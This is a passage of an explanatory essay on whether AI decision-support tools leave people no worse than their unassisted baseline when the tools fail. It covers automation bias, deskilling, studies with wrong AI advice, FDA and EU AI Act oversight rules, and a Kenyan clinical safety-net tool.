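# Designing AI assistance so that failure falls back to the unassisted baseline

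## What it means for assistance to fall back to the baseline

AI assistance is software that helps people with work they could already do in some way, such as reading an X-ray, choosing a drug, flying an aircraft or writing code. Some systems only give advice, such as a risk score, which has no effect until someone acts on it. Others, called agents, act on their own, editing files or sending messages without a person approving each step. People who build, buy or regulate either kind often say that users can always ignore the tool or switch it off, so the worst a failure can do is put them back where they were before they had it.

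Lawmakers have relied on people's ability to set aside a system's output. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, the duty applies from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. In the US, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), written for the Food and Drug Administration, explains that some clinical software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and so rely on their own judgment.

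Software can include a button that dismisses a suggestion, but whether the button helps depends on the person noticing in time that the suggestion is bad, and on what they can still do without the AI, given the time and colleagues they have left. So "you can always ignore it" is at least as much a claim about people and organisations as about software. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* makes the more general point that nobody deploys AI in isolation, only inside human workflows.

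### Two baselines, four kinds of failure

"Where they were before" is ambiguous. The *original baseline* is how well people did the task when measured before the assistance arrived. The *current baseline* is how well the same people or organisation would do the task today without it. The two are equal on launch day, but the current baseline can later fall below the original or, in principle, rise above it, since people sometimes learn from a tool.

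"Failure" also covers more than one case. In a *known loss*, the assistance is absent and the user knows it, as in an announced outage. The user goes back to working alone, perhaps after some fumbling.

In a *silent loss*, the assistance has stopped or degraded without the user knowing. A doctor who counts on the record system to warn of a missed test will take the lack of a warning to mean that no test was missed. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* describes defects in such software as surprisingly common and notes that missing alerts can go undetected for long periods. A frequent cause is a change elsewhere, for instance in the codes the hospital uses for its data. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal article, quotes a 2016 analysis in which Wright and others judged that hospitals' ways of catching these malfunctions before they reach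 users were inadequate.

*Wrong output* is incorrect advice that looks like the tool's correct advice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the typical case, in which a usually reliable system receives an input unlike its training data and confidently predicts a low risk of cancer, and a busy clinician does not question the prediction.

*Wrong action* occurs when an agent changes something in the world that it should not have changed. Ignoring the agent doesn't help once the change is made, so the outcome depends on how soon somebody notices and whether they can undo it.

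### The property

Write $B_0$ for the original baseline, $B_t$ for the current baseline, and $A_f$ for how well people do when the assistance fails in way $f$. Assistance is *fail-to-baseline* for failure $f$ if

$$A_f \ge B_0,$$

or, where someone has stated a margin in advance, if $A_f$ falls short of $B_0$ by no more than that margin. The subscript matters. A tool may have the property for announced outages and lack it for wrong advice, so "it falls back to the baseline" means little until the speaker names a failure.

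When the property does not hold, the shortfall splits in two:

$$B_0 - A_f = (B_0 - B_t) + (B_t - A_f).$$

The difference $B_0 - B_t$ is skill and workflow lost over time. This loss occurs before anything breaks and does not appear in an outage log. The difference $B_t - A_f$ is the harm done by the failure itself, meaning how much worse people do with the failed tool than they would do today with no tool. The equation only adds and subtracts $B_t$, so it proves nothing by itself, but it is useful because it separates two losses with different remedies. Practice and staffing protect $B_t$, while alarms, better interfaces and an undo function reduce $B_t - A_f$. In a well-handled announced outage, $B_t - A_f$ is close to zero, and the outcome depends almost entirely on whether people have stayed in practice at working without the tool.

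### A worked example

In an invented example, people working alone get 80% of 1,000 equally hard cases right. The tool is right on 900. With its help, people get 92% of those 900 right and 50% of the other 100.

| | Cases | Right alone | Right with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 900 | 720 | 828 |
| Tool is wrong | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 878 |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 87.8%. But on the 100 cases where the tool errs, accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, so the tool does not fall back to the unassisted baseline when its output is wrong.

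Average accuracy can hide this problem. If the tool errs on a share $e$ of cases, assisted accuracy is $0.92(1-e) + 0.50e$, which falls to 0.80 only when $e = 0.12/0.42$, or about 28.6%. A tool could therefore be wrong on a quarter of all cases and still look like an improvement. Researchers usually find average gains too. MIT Sloan reports that Malone, Vaccaro and a colleague pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, though no better than AI alone. This average doesn't show whether people fall back to their unassisted performance when the AI fails.

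The 78 extra right answers per 1,000 are worth having, but they are the net result of 108 more right answers in one group of cases and 30 fewer in another group of 100. They don't show that the tool "can't leave you worse off", which is a poor description of the odds for anyone whose case is among those 100.

Suppose that after some years unassisted skill has slipped to 74%. During an announced outage, people now get 60 fewer cases right per 1,000 than at the original baseline. All of that loss is $B_0 - B_t$, since nobody received bad advice. If people still score 50% where the tool errs, the 30-point shortfall there now consists of 6 points of lost skill and 24 points of harm from the wrong advice.

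Real readers show a similar pattern, with a smaller drop. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants interpreted the same images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

The invented example assumed that the cases were equally hard, but real tools tend to err on unusual cases. Suppose people alone would get only 55% of the 100 cases where the tool erred right. Then the fall to 50% is 5 points, not 30, and the difficulty of the cases explains most of the apparent damage. If the tool instead errs on cases that people find easy, and they would have scored 95% alone, the fall is 45 points. Both variants are compatible with an 80% average over the full 1,000 cases, so $B_0$ has to come from the same cases as $A_f$.

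That is awkward in practice because the original baseline predates the tool. An organisation can save a set of cases with settled answers, record how staff do on them before launch, and later check which cases the tool gets wrong. An organisation that skipped this step cannot easily recover the original baseline. Asking users for an answer before showing them the advice, as the radiography study did, gives the current baseline. The two baselines are nearly the same for people new to the tool, but they may differ after two years of daily use.

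### Why people follow bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid's errors and to miss what it fails to flag. Faruq and Deoras call these errors of commission and omission, and add that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to consider anything else. Their examples therefore distinguish software that estimates a patient's risk of some future cardiovascular event, which can be exempt from the FDA's device rules, from software that predicts one within 24 hours, which cannot.

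The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI.

Advice can make decisions worse even when the person receiving it is neither lazy nor credulous. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models an unbiased decision maker who interprets the advice correctly, decides how much more information is worth the effort of gathering, and then acts. In its example, a patient has one of three conditions. Treatment helps a great deal in the severe condition, helps slightly in the low-risk one, and does harm in the third. Without advice, the decision maker looks for diagnostic information before choosing. Advice can make the decision maker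 sure enough to stop looking, and the final choices can then be worse on average than without it. The saved effort compensates the decision maker for the worse choices, but the patient doesn't benefit from it.

The advice in that model need not be faulty, so the freedom to ignore a tool does not guarantee the baseline even when the tool works as intended. But Chen and colleagues prove that when only two conditions are possible, correctly interpreted advice never lowers the average quality of decisions, whatever the payoffs. With three or more conditions it can, though the theorem does not establish how often.

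People can also go wrong by treating an AI's view as independent of their own when the two draw on overlapping information, as a doctor and a program do when both have looked at the same scan. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake. When the overlap is heavy, the mistake does so much harm in the model that having a person decide with the AI's advice is never the best option, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

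The AI Act addresses automation bias by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, objects that the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The objection seems right, because awareness of the bias does little to help an overseer who is working to a deadline or using a screen that makes accepting an output quicker than checking it.

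### Lost skills and missing steps

Everything so far concerns $B_t - A_f$. The classic worry about $B_t$ itself comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable, but then leave the operators with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

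*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because assistance has reduced its practice. In Bainbridge's account, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now be a novice at the controls. Knowledge also fades, as does the feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that feel, but someone called to an emergency has no time to do so. An emergency also usually means that something unusual is wrong, so the person taking over needs more skill than average.

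She also observed that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have. This lowers $B_t$ even if no individual forgets anything. She proposed periods of hands-on control in each shift or practice on a simulator, and concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice.

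The paper argues from studies of operators and gives little detail on how fast skill fades, or in which jobs. Even so, its argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three domains and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

*Workflow removal* is dropping the staff, steps or equipment that did the work before the assistance arrived. Unlike deskilling, it is usually deliberate, and it is often the source of the savings. The remaining staff may be as skilled as before but too few to do the work. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that withdrawing an AI system seldom restores the earlier conditions, because routines built around the system remain and the judgment it displaced does not return by itself. The evidence for this is limited. Frimpong concedes that no public account shows how Amazon's recruiters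 worked after the company abandoned its experimental hiring tool, and says that companies rarely document what happens after they switch a system off.

### Stopping safely and carrying on

Fail-to-baseline is easy to confuse with two older engineering terms. A *fail-safe* system stops in a harmless state when it breaks, like a machine that cuts its own power. A *fail-operational* system keeps working through a fault, usually on a backup. Bainbridge drew the same contrast without using these terms, writing that a process should shut itself down where that is simple and cheap, but that an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised instead.

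"Fail-safe" and "fail-operational" describe what the machine does, whereas "fail-to-baseline" describes how the work turns out. Article 14's requirement of a "stop" button that brings a system to a halt in a safe state is a fail-safe requirement. Stopping the system turns other failures into a known loss, which is a gain, but people must then do the work at $B_t$. If $B_t$ has fallen below $B_0$, the fail-to-baseline property doesn't hold, even though the software worked correctly. Fail-operational design has a different weakness, which is that the better it works, the less often anyone does the task by hand.

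Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Graceful degradation, though admired, can turn a known loss into a silent one, because an automatic controller that compensates for a growing fault also hides it until the trend is beyond control.

### Counterfactual harm

$A_f$ and $B_0$ are averages, so if a tool corrects ten of a person's errors and causes ten others, the average doesn't change. *Counterfactual harm* refers to the cases that the person would have got right alone but got wrong with help. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) develops the idea for tools that narrow the possible answers to a shortlist and require the user to choose from it.

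No one can observe such a harm directly, because no one can do the same case for the first time both with and without the tool. In the invented example, people get 80 of the 100 cases where the tool errs right alone and 50 right with help, so at least 30 answers, and possibly as many as 50, went from right to wrong. In the other 900 cases, assisted people make 72 errors, and they might have answered anywhere from none to all of those cases correctly without the tool. The table is therefore consistent with any total from 30 to 122 harmed cases per 1,000.

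A firmer estimate of harm requires an assumption. Straitouri and colleagues assume that shortening the list never causes a person to fail where they would have succeeded, as long as the right answer is still on it. Harm then occurs exactly when the person would have been right unassisted and the shortlist omits the right answer, so researchers can estimate it from unassisted answers before anyone deploys the tool. They acknowledge that no experiment can verify the assumption. They tested the method on people's classifications of distorted photographs. Every setting that narrowed the options did some harm, and when they capped harm at 1% of cases, the most accurate settings exceeded the cap. Classifying distorted photographs is very different from clinical work, and these users were not free to ignore the tool.

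When users are free to choose their own answer, researchers can ask for it before showing them the system's, then check whether they abandon it. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians replaced their own correct decision with the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to conversations in which a person and an AI exchange lists of candidate answers over several rounds. The user limits how often the AI's list may omit a correct answer that the person already had. The user also defines "already had", for example as being on the person's current list or having been proposed at least once. The method then adjusts the AI's lists from one problem to the next to stay within the limit, without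 assuming anything about how people behave. The guarantee covers the AI's lists, not the person's final answer, although human accuracy changed in the experiments as the limits were tightened or loosened. The method also requires someone to reveal the correct answer after every problem, which isn't possible in the many workplaces where nobody learns it.

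## Experiments that gave people wrong advice

Researchers can study wrong output fairly easily by giving people bad advice and counting how many follow it. To show that people fall below the unassisted baseline, they also need a group that does the same cases with no advice, and many experiments on automation bias have no such group. These experiments compare people who received wrong advice with people who received correct advice, which measures the effect of an error but doesn't show how either group would have done alone. Suppose people score 60% unaided, 85% with good advice and 70% with bad advice, perhaps because the bad advice still contains something useful. The error lowers their score by 15 points, but they still score 10 points higher than they would without the tool.

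Most participants in the experiments below were new to the tool they used, so they had not lost skill by relying on it, and their unassisted scores can serve as both baselines.

### A monitoring aid that sometimes failed

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students fly simulated flights, half with a computerised aid and half without. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first study to directly compare cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help.

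In the task Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, participants used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the right button. The aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told its users that it was very reliable but could make mistakes, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

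Each participant faced 100 events. The aid prompted correctly on 88, stayed silent on six, and on the remaining six gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map. The missed prompts are small-scale examples of silent loss, and the false prompts are examples of wrong output.

| Events | Number | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid prompts correctly | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 |
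| Aid stays silent | 6 | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| Aid prompts wrongly | 6 | about 6.0 | 2.08 |
| All | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, against 3% for people without it. They also followed 65% of the false prompts. Nearly a quarter of the people with the aid followed all six, and only one person followed none. The unassisted figure for false prompts is approximate because it comes from subtracting the two rows above it from the total. On the unannounced events, the experimenters counted any response as noticing, even a wrong one, which may help explain why unassisted people look so much better there than on the 88 ordinary events.

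In the 1999 experiment, people with the aid gave about five more correct responses over all 100 events than people without it. The abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the twelve events on which the aid failed but not of the full set. Each correct prompt added about 0.13 correct responses and each failure removed about 0.52, so the aid would have had to fail on roughly 20% of events, instead of 12%, before its users did worse overall. This assumes that they would have kept trusting it as much, which is doubtful at that failure rate. The results follow the same pattern as the invented example earlier.

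The aid's users thought it failed about three times as often as it did and still didn't check it, so naive faith in the computer does not explain the result very well. The aid was right 94% of the time in each of its two jobs, announcing events and giving instructions, but its users put both figures at around 82%. Those who believed that the aid was there to take over responsibility for the monitoring missed more events. They also didn't visibly use the attention they saved, since they tracked the target no better than the others and found the work just as hard.

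The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and missing a gauge had no consequences. But Aviation Today describes trials in which professional pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. Five other indicators could have shown them that there was no fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, though they wrote afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Those trials had no unassisted crews, but in a separate study that the article mentions, 75% of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists.

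### Risk scores that reversed nurses' judgment

The students' aid failed on events that people almost never missed by themselves. A study of nurses, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, found a similar combination in a medical tool. Its researchers gave their own account in AI Frontiers. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten historical cases from intensive care, and to rate from 1 to 10 how concerned they were about each patient. There were four display conditions:

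- no AI assistance;
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- the patient's vital signs with AI annotations that highlighted the relevant data;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Someone who does this well is very concerned about the patients who had an emergency and much less concerned about the others. What counts is therefore the gap between the two sets of ratings. Write $D$ for the average concern about emergency patients minus the average concern about the rest, with $D_0$ for its value without AI and $D_{AI}$ for its value with AI. In simplified form, the change in performance is

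$$\frac{D_{AI} - D_0}{D_0}.$$

Suppose that nurses without AI rate emergencies at 7 on average and other patients at 4, so that $D_0 = 3$. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline closes it, and the ratings no longer separate the two kinds of patient. A larger decline makes the gap negative. At a 120% decline it is −0.6, so nurses are on average more worried about patients who are fine than about those who are about to collapse.

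When the AI's predictions were most correct, participants did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. At 96% worse, they could barely tell emergencies from non-emergencies. At 120% worse, they tended to rate non-emergencies as more urgent than emergencies, so a nurse who used those ratings to set priorities would tend to see the wrong patients first.

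These percentages are relative to the unassisted gap. If that gap was one point on the ten-point scale, a 120% decline is a shift of 1.2 points, and if it was five points, the shift is six. The reversal is real in either case, but how alarming it is depends on the size of the gap, which the percentages don't show. The sample was also almost entirely students. The researchers write that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes, but the sample included only a dozen licensed nurses, too few to settle that.

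The fall was so large partly because the algorithm struggled with cases that nurses without AI handled easily. This is the least favorable variant of the earlier worked example. The nurses and the algorithm looked complementary, each strong where the other was weak, but misleading predictions cancelled the nurses' advantage on the cases they found easy.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect on the nurses' judgment, in both directions. This is evidence against the idea that showing the relevant data next to a score will lead people to catch a bad score. Further analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. The researchers conclude that the AI changed how nurses thought about a patient, and that the nurses were neither lazy nor knowingly deferring to it.

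The researchers call their method *joint activity testing*. It measures how people and the AI perform together on cases chosen to vary in difficulty and to include good, mediocre and failing AI performance. People also work without the AI, and the testers report people's results at each level of AI performance instead of averaging over all the cases. In the notation used earlier, such a test estimates $A_f$ separately for good and bad output and compares each with unassisted performance.

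AI Frontiers adds two arguments for testing this way. First, every tool the group tested had looked impressive on its own, which put pressure on organisations to deploy it. Second, fixing a failure found in testing is not enough, because no set of cases covers everything that will happen in use and the fix can introduce new faults. The researchers would prefer evaluators to focus on whether professionals can notice and recover from unexpected failures. They admit that the method is slow, expensive and demanding to run. They are also developing software to make it easier, so they have an interest in its adoption, though the basic design would be sound whoever proposed it.

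### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026) report a much larger experiment with the consulting firm BCG and 758 of its consultants. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. Everyone first did a similar task unaided. The title refers to the uneven limits of AI, which may be able to do only one of two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant.

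About half of the consultants worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, a task well within GPT-4's abilities. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the 18 subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and received quality ratings about 32% higher.

The other half had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The right answer depended on details in the interviews, though the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. According to Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews, and consultants who used it tended to follow its advice and choose the wrong brand. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those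 with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the overview.

Both AI groups fell clearly below the unassisted baseline, one by 14 points and the other by 24. The participants were good at the task and had reasons to try hard, since the top fifth of performers earned a note to their supervisors and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their bonus. They had the spreadsheet and the interviews in front of them throughout. The AI groups spent 18% and 30% less time on the case than the unassisted group, though there was no reward for finishing early.

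The overview of prompting seems to have made matters worse, though the difference between the two AI groups is only weakly significant. It may have made people more confident in the tool or led them to hand over more of the analysis, and either would fit the extra time they saved.

Graders who did not know the right answer also scored how clear and persuasive each recommendation was. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher on a ten-point scale than those without. This matters if a manager is expected to catch mistakes later, because with AI more of the recommendations the manager sees are wrong, and the wrong ones are better argued.

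Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested possible tasks until they found one that GPT-4 would fail. They acknowledge that using only one such task is a limitation. The participants were also early in their careers, and the model dates from April 2023. Current models are far more capable and would get many such cases right. The experiment therefore shows what happened when consultants received wrong output, but not how often they will receive it today.

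### When the control group has AI too

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

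Physicians could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. Blinded graders scored the quality of each physician's reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with planted errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

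Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial measures how much worse physicians did with erroneous advice than with good advice. It cannot show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done without ChatGPT.

Rough arithmetic suggests that they may not have. The 73.3% is an average over three vignettes with errors and three without. If the physicians matched the control group on the three without errors, they scored about 62% on the three with errors, a fall of 23 points. An unassisted score has to come from a different trial. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also recruited AI-trained physicians in Pakistan and gave them up to six vignettes in 75 minutes. Those restricted to conventional resources scored 42.6%, and those who could also use a language model scored 71.4%.

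Physicians scored 62% with wrong advice in one trial and 42.6% with no advice in the other, but the comparison is too loose to rely on. Physicians with good AI advice scored 71.4% in one trial and 84.9% in the other, so the cases or the marking probably differed. A recommendation with a planted error could also still have listed sensible tests and alternative diagnoses, which would have earned marks under this scoring. The gap still shows why the wrong-advice trial needed an unassisted group, because its result is equally compatible with a tool that leaves doctors better off even when it is wrong.

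### Whether planted errors exaggerate the harm

A fair objection to these experiments is that they are artificial. Researchers choose the errors, make them far more common than they would be in a decent product, and test people on written cases with no patient present.

Most of these complaints also apply to an experiment on mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. This experiment also compares right suggestions with wrong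 ones, so it measures how much accuracy drops when a suggestion is wrong, not how far it falls below the unassisted baseline. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice.

How much the objection weakens the evidence depends on which claim the evidence supports. The share of wrong advice matters for average harm. A tool that errs on 30% or 50% of cases does more total damage than one that errs on 2%, so harm in a hospital can't be estimated by multiplying these experimental results by its number of patients. But $A_f$ is measured only on the cases where the tool is wrong, so making errors rarer does not automatically improve it. Rarer errors could even make it worse, because people who see an error every third case may become suspicious, while people who haven't seen one for a month have little reason to look.

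The choice of errors is a more serious problem. Planting errors on easy cases will produce a large fall in performance, for the reason given above, while planting them on cases that everybody gets wrong will produce hardly any. The nurse study is less exposed to this problem because its misleading predictions seem to have been the algorithm's own mistakes on real patients. Those mistakes happened to occur on easy cases, and performance fell more than in most studies with planted errors. Another tool might err mainly on cases that people also find hard. The radiography study found a much smaller drop, but its participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them.

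*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on diagnostic advice from language models comes from static written cases, or vignettes, and similarly structured tasks. A vignette ends when the participant answers, whereas a doctor in a clinic can recover from bad advice by ordering another test, asking a colleague, or seeing the patient again next week. But clinics also have interruptions, queues and tired staff, which make checking less likely. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without studying real clinics, and few researchers have done so. The next section describes one trial that did, of a tool called AI Consult in Kenyan clinics.

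In the experiments with an unassisted group, people given wrong output did worse than people given none. This was true of students at a simulator, nurses with a risk score and consultants with a business case. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals with the same result. These findings are enough to reject the general claim that wrong advice only returns people to their unassisted baseline. The drop ranged from modest to a complete reversal, so a figure from one tool is of little use for predicting the drop with another.

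### What warnings depend on

Warnings are an obvious remedy, and several of these participants had received one. The students knew that the aid could be wrong, and the physicians in Pakistan had received days of training on exactly this subject. But these warnings were general. People who know only that some of the advice is bad, and not which, can act on that only by checking all of it or by trusting all of it a little less.

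Checking everything uses up the time the tool was supposed to save, and trusting everything less means rejecting some good advice. In the trial with an unassisted group, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, so they were already losing marks by not consulting it or by departing from its recommendations. More scepticism would have protected them from errors but reduced their adjusted gain of 27.5 points.

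Skitka describes a second experiment with the flight task. Some participants learned that they could check the aid's prompts, others that they had to, and others what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every prompt. Some worked alone and some in pairs. Across conditions, 51% missed at least one event that the aid failed to announce, and the average was 1.85 misses out of six. The word "Verify" could hardly have helped with these events, since the aid gave no prompt for them.

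A warning shown only on doubtful cases could do better if those cases can be identified at the time, perhaps by the model's own confidence or by disagreement between two models. Suppose a tool errs on 10 cases in 100, and a warning appears on 6 of those 10 and on 9 of the 90 where the tool is right. A case with a warning then has a 40% chance of being wrong, so it is well worth checking. But 4 of the 85 cases without a warning are also wrong, and a user who has come to rely on the warning has less reason to check them than before.

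If the signal were useless, the same 15 warnings would catch only one or two of the ten errors, and users would soon stop reading them. Even with a useful signal, warnings most easily catch errors where the model is already unsure, and are most likely to miss its confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, which people most need help with.

### Laws that rely on independent review

The US exemption for some clinical software, described earlier, dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. The first, in the summary by the law firm behind Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns. Another firm sets out the other three in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's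 Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The maker must intend the software

- to display, analyse or print medical information;
- to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker is not intending the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

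According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends meeting the last of these by using the software or its labelling to state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and to describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated.

This criterion concerns what the maker intends and what the clinician has the opportunity to do, so software can meet it even if clinicians never review anything. The experiments cast doubt on it, because both groups of participants fell below the unassisted baseline despite having excellent opportunities for review. The students had gauges that they knew to be infallible on the same screen as the false prompts, and the consultants had every document that the right answer depended on. Explanations may not help much either. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that showing a rationale for an AI's output does not consistently reduce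 automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality research, has written that human review is not always effective and consistent.

The exemption does not cover some of the worst cases. A tool that reads mammograms fails the first criterion because it analyses an image. A tool that predicts imminent emergencies, like the one in the nurse study, would probably still count as a device, given the FDA's stance on urgent predictions. Of the experiments above, the trials in Pakistan are the closest to what the exemption covers, and there the unassisted physicians did far worse than those with AI, so regulation that delayed such a tool would also have drawbacks.

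The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022. The revision changed how the FDA reads the four criteria, which are set by statute and stayed the same. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, reports that the agency relaxed its reading of the third criterion to more explicitly permit software that gives a single recommendation, and that it added more examples. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* describes the change for single recommendations as enforcement discretion, which means the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software.

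This could matter for automation bias, because a clinician has to choose from a list of options but can simply accept a single recommendation. None of the experiments above compared the two formats, so the effect is a guess. The FDA made the change without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size. They report that the agency's commissioner presented the revisions as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote AI innovation.

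Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, by naming automation bias. It requires that overseers be kept aware of the bias, particularly when a system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. This requirement does not yet apply to stand-alone systems.

The students in the 1999 experiment had much of the awareness that Article 14 describes, but still missed many events that the aid did not announce. AI Frontiers criticises Article 14 and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST for calling for human oversight without examining how AI affects overseers' decisions. Regulators could examine this effect by asking makers for a joint activity test, with separate results for cases where the AI is wrong. Given the cost of such tests, it would make sense to start with tools whose errors are hard to correct afterwards.

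## A safety net in Kenyan clinics

In most of the experiments above, people saw the AI's advice before they had settled on an answer. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool that checks a clinician's decision only after the clinician has written it down. Such a tool is a *safety net*, meaning assistance that checks work a person has already done and interrupts only when it detects a problem. This kind of assistance should be the most likely to fall back to the original baseline when it is switched off, because the person was already doing the whole job.

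Patients at Penda usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a year's internship and often has no specialist to ask. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one officer, Vyonne Njeri, examining a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow alert suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart condition that she believes she would have missed without the alert.

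### How AI Consult works

The tool is called AI Consult. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain its design in detail. The officer types into the electronic record as usual. Each time the officer finishes an important field (the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medications) and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's name. The prompt includes Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad notes. Within about three seconds, the model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

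- green, a tick, means no concerns;
- yellow, a ringing bell, means moderate concerns, which the officer can open or ignore;
- red, a pop-up, means a safety-critical concern, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer can change the note, which triggers another check, or leave it alone.

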